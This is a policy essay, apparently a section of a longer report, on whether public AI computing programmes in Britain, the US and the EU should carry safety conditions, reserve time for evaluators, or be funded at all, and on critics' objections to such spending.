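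*Future of compute review*, by Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2022), asked for more compute for British academics, especially those working on AI safety and security. In the United States, Cary's *Recommendations for the National AI Research Resource Task Force* called for NAIRR to support safety and security research. Stanford HAI's *Recommendations on Implementing Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022) backed the Task Force's interim plan to allocate resources specifically to research on trustworthiness. The final allocation rules did not include that provision.

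The strongest objection is that officials would have too much discretion. The AI Office would choose and support the evaluators whose findings it might then use against a company, so the company could fairly question their independence. Officials could also label almost anything "safety", as the broad counts of NAIRR awards showed. An outside panel and a public list of grants would address most of these concerns. To answer the other common complaint, that reserved capacity sits idle, a rule could return unused hours to the general pool every few months.

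### Do the rules fall on the wrong people?

Safety conditions on public computing time apply mostly to academics, who make up most of the users. A professor who wants 500,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI would have to write about possible harms, while a company that rents the same amount from a cloud provider would not. This seems backwards, since companies train nearly all of the most capable models.

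Supporters of tiered access anticipated the complaint and proposed rules for companies too. Whittlestone and colleagues wanted companies to report very large training runs and cloud providers to verify their biggest customers' identities, as banks do. GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* applied the slogan "more compute, more responsibility" to companies as well. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed some of the British submissions. Their support is more credible because a duty to report training runs would have applied directly to their employers, whereas tiers on AIRR alone would have placed no burden on those companies.

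The law has since addressed part of the problem, because a company training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP now faces far more rules than a professor using 10²⁴. But a start-up working between those two levels can still train a fairly capable model on rented chips without oversight.

Britain could close some of that gap on its own machines. The *Strategic Assets* page of Sovereign AI, the investment fund, lists four core criteria for companies that want AIRR time, none of which concerns safety: relevance to British capability, a pathway to growth, technical quality and a real need for compute. If the government introduced tiers for academics and exempted start-ups, the professor's complaint would be entirely justified.

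### Why not leave it to the law?

One view is that an operator should require users to obey the law and add no conditions of its own, because a law covers everyone, defines its terms and lets people appeal. The University of Bristol already has to run the Isambard-AI project in line with "all applicable ethical, legal and regulatory requirements".

This would be enough if the law covered the work, but Europe's AI Act mostly exempts research. Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou (2026) warn in *The AI Gigafactory* that the exemption may widen. They report that the European Commission's plans to simplify its digital laws would limit and delay some duties for AI systems, and would redefine scientific research in a way that blurs the line between research and innovation. If more commercial work counts as research, the Act will cover less of it, and safety will depend more on the conditions attached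 to public computing time.

Access conditions won't stop a determined criminal, because anyone the operator turns away can rent chips elsewhere, and 30 GPU-hours are not hard to find. But they can make a careless team think about containment before starting, and keep the state from paying for work it would regret. These benefits are modest, but they require only a two-page form.

Vague conditions are worse than none for an applicant who can't tell what they prohibit. The EU's test of "trustworthy and ethical" AI is vague in this way, as is part of the proposal from Bas and Acelas, who wanted reviewers to confirm that a project had a positive impact overall and carried no "unacceptable risks". Two honest reviewers could easily disagree about whether a face-recognition project meets those tests. Empire AI, a computing consortium in New York, has no central test and tells users to follow the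 ethics standards of their own institutions. Applicants at least know whose rules apply, but the rules can differ between campuses, and a university's ethics committee may know little about how models fail.

A short public list of questions would be fairer than either. Applicants would answer yes or no to questions such as "Will the project remove a model's safeguards?" A yes would lead to a review, not an automatic refusal, and any applicant the operator refused would get written reasons and could appeal.

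### Would more access make AI safer?

People who defend public compute as a safety measure assume that outsiders will use it to check on companies. The NAIRR Task Force listed AI safety among the fields that wider access would help, and the British submission *Future of compute review* argued that better-equipped academics would improve the scrutiny of commercial research. But most people who get time on a public machine want to make AI do something new. If a programme spends 98 per cent of its hours on new capabilities and 2 per cent on scrutiny, it could speed up the technology more than it helps anyone control it.

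The small size of today's public machines is a partial answer, because the computing power used by a few hundred university projects will hardly change how fast frontier AI advances. Their ideas could, however. Bas and Acelas point out that academics invented many of the methods behind modern machine learning, and that companies can reuse at large scale what a university develops at small scale. This supports funding academics, as they intended, but it applies equally to methods that make models more powerful.

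To deal with this, Bas and Acelas want the EU to favour technologies that reduce risk or help with defence, and to avoid those that increase it. That preference is hard to apply to borderline work such as Stanford's robot project, but easier to apply to a tool for finding backdoors, which is plainly defensive. Reserving time for evaluators follows the same logic and requires fewer fine judgements from reviewers.

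### The case against the spending itself

Some critics object to the programmes whatever conditions they carry. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two American research institutes that study technology's effects on society, told the NAIRR Task Force to recommend against building a shared resource. They argued that it would have to license its infrastructure from the same large companies whose power it was meant to challenge, and would make those companies harder to regulate. They preferred funding for scholarships and research in neglected fields. They also pointed out that lawyers, anthropologists, historians and community groups have found serious harms from AI without a supercomputer.

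Supporters replied in The Hill that the government could buy cloud credits at first while it built public machines for the long term. Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) reported that AI Now's co-director Sarah Myers West was still sceptical when the pilot began. Government agencies have since supplied resources to more of the pilot's projects than companies have, so AI Now was too pessimistic about public machines. But the pilot still relies partly on companies, and many public machines run on Nvidia's chips.

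The objection is stronger for Europe's gigafactories. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, thinks they look more like a public subsidy for private enterprise than EuroHPC's earlier programmes did. Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou describe the EU as a "minority tenant" in buildings it helps to pay for, and want computing time there to depend on public-interest goals. Open Future notes that the tender promises operators "exceptional revenue predictability", because governments commit in advance to buying time. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) attacks American federal support for the AI boom more broadly, calling it a "corporate takeover of state capacity".

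Safety conditions don't address these critics' objection, because the chip company gets paid whatever the user promises. Davies and Vipra suggest more relevant remedies, such as testing smaller firms' hardware on public machines, keeping lobbyists away from funding decisions and enforcing competition law. But the objection isn't a reason to reject safety conditions either, since a government that is going to subsidise these companies anyway may as well ask for something in return.

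A government may not need to offer a subsidy to secure conditions. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that governments shouldn't spend scarce public money on an industry as lucrative as data centres, and should bargain with faster approvals instead. They would offer a fast track to projects that use clean energy, invest in the grid or make tax commitments. They estimate that a one-year delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over the site's life. Their advice concerns commercial sites, so it doesn't rule out subsidising a university supercomputer.

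A government could add computing time for safety evaluators to that list. On the same estimates, a new site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so 1 per cent of that capacity would be worth about $24 million a year. Over the twelve years the model covers, the owner would give up less than $300 million to avoid a loss of $550 million. The public would get the computing time free, from companies that conditions on university machines could not bind.
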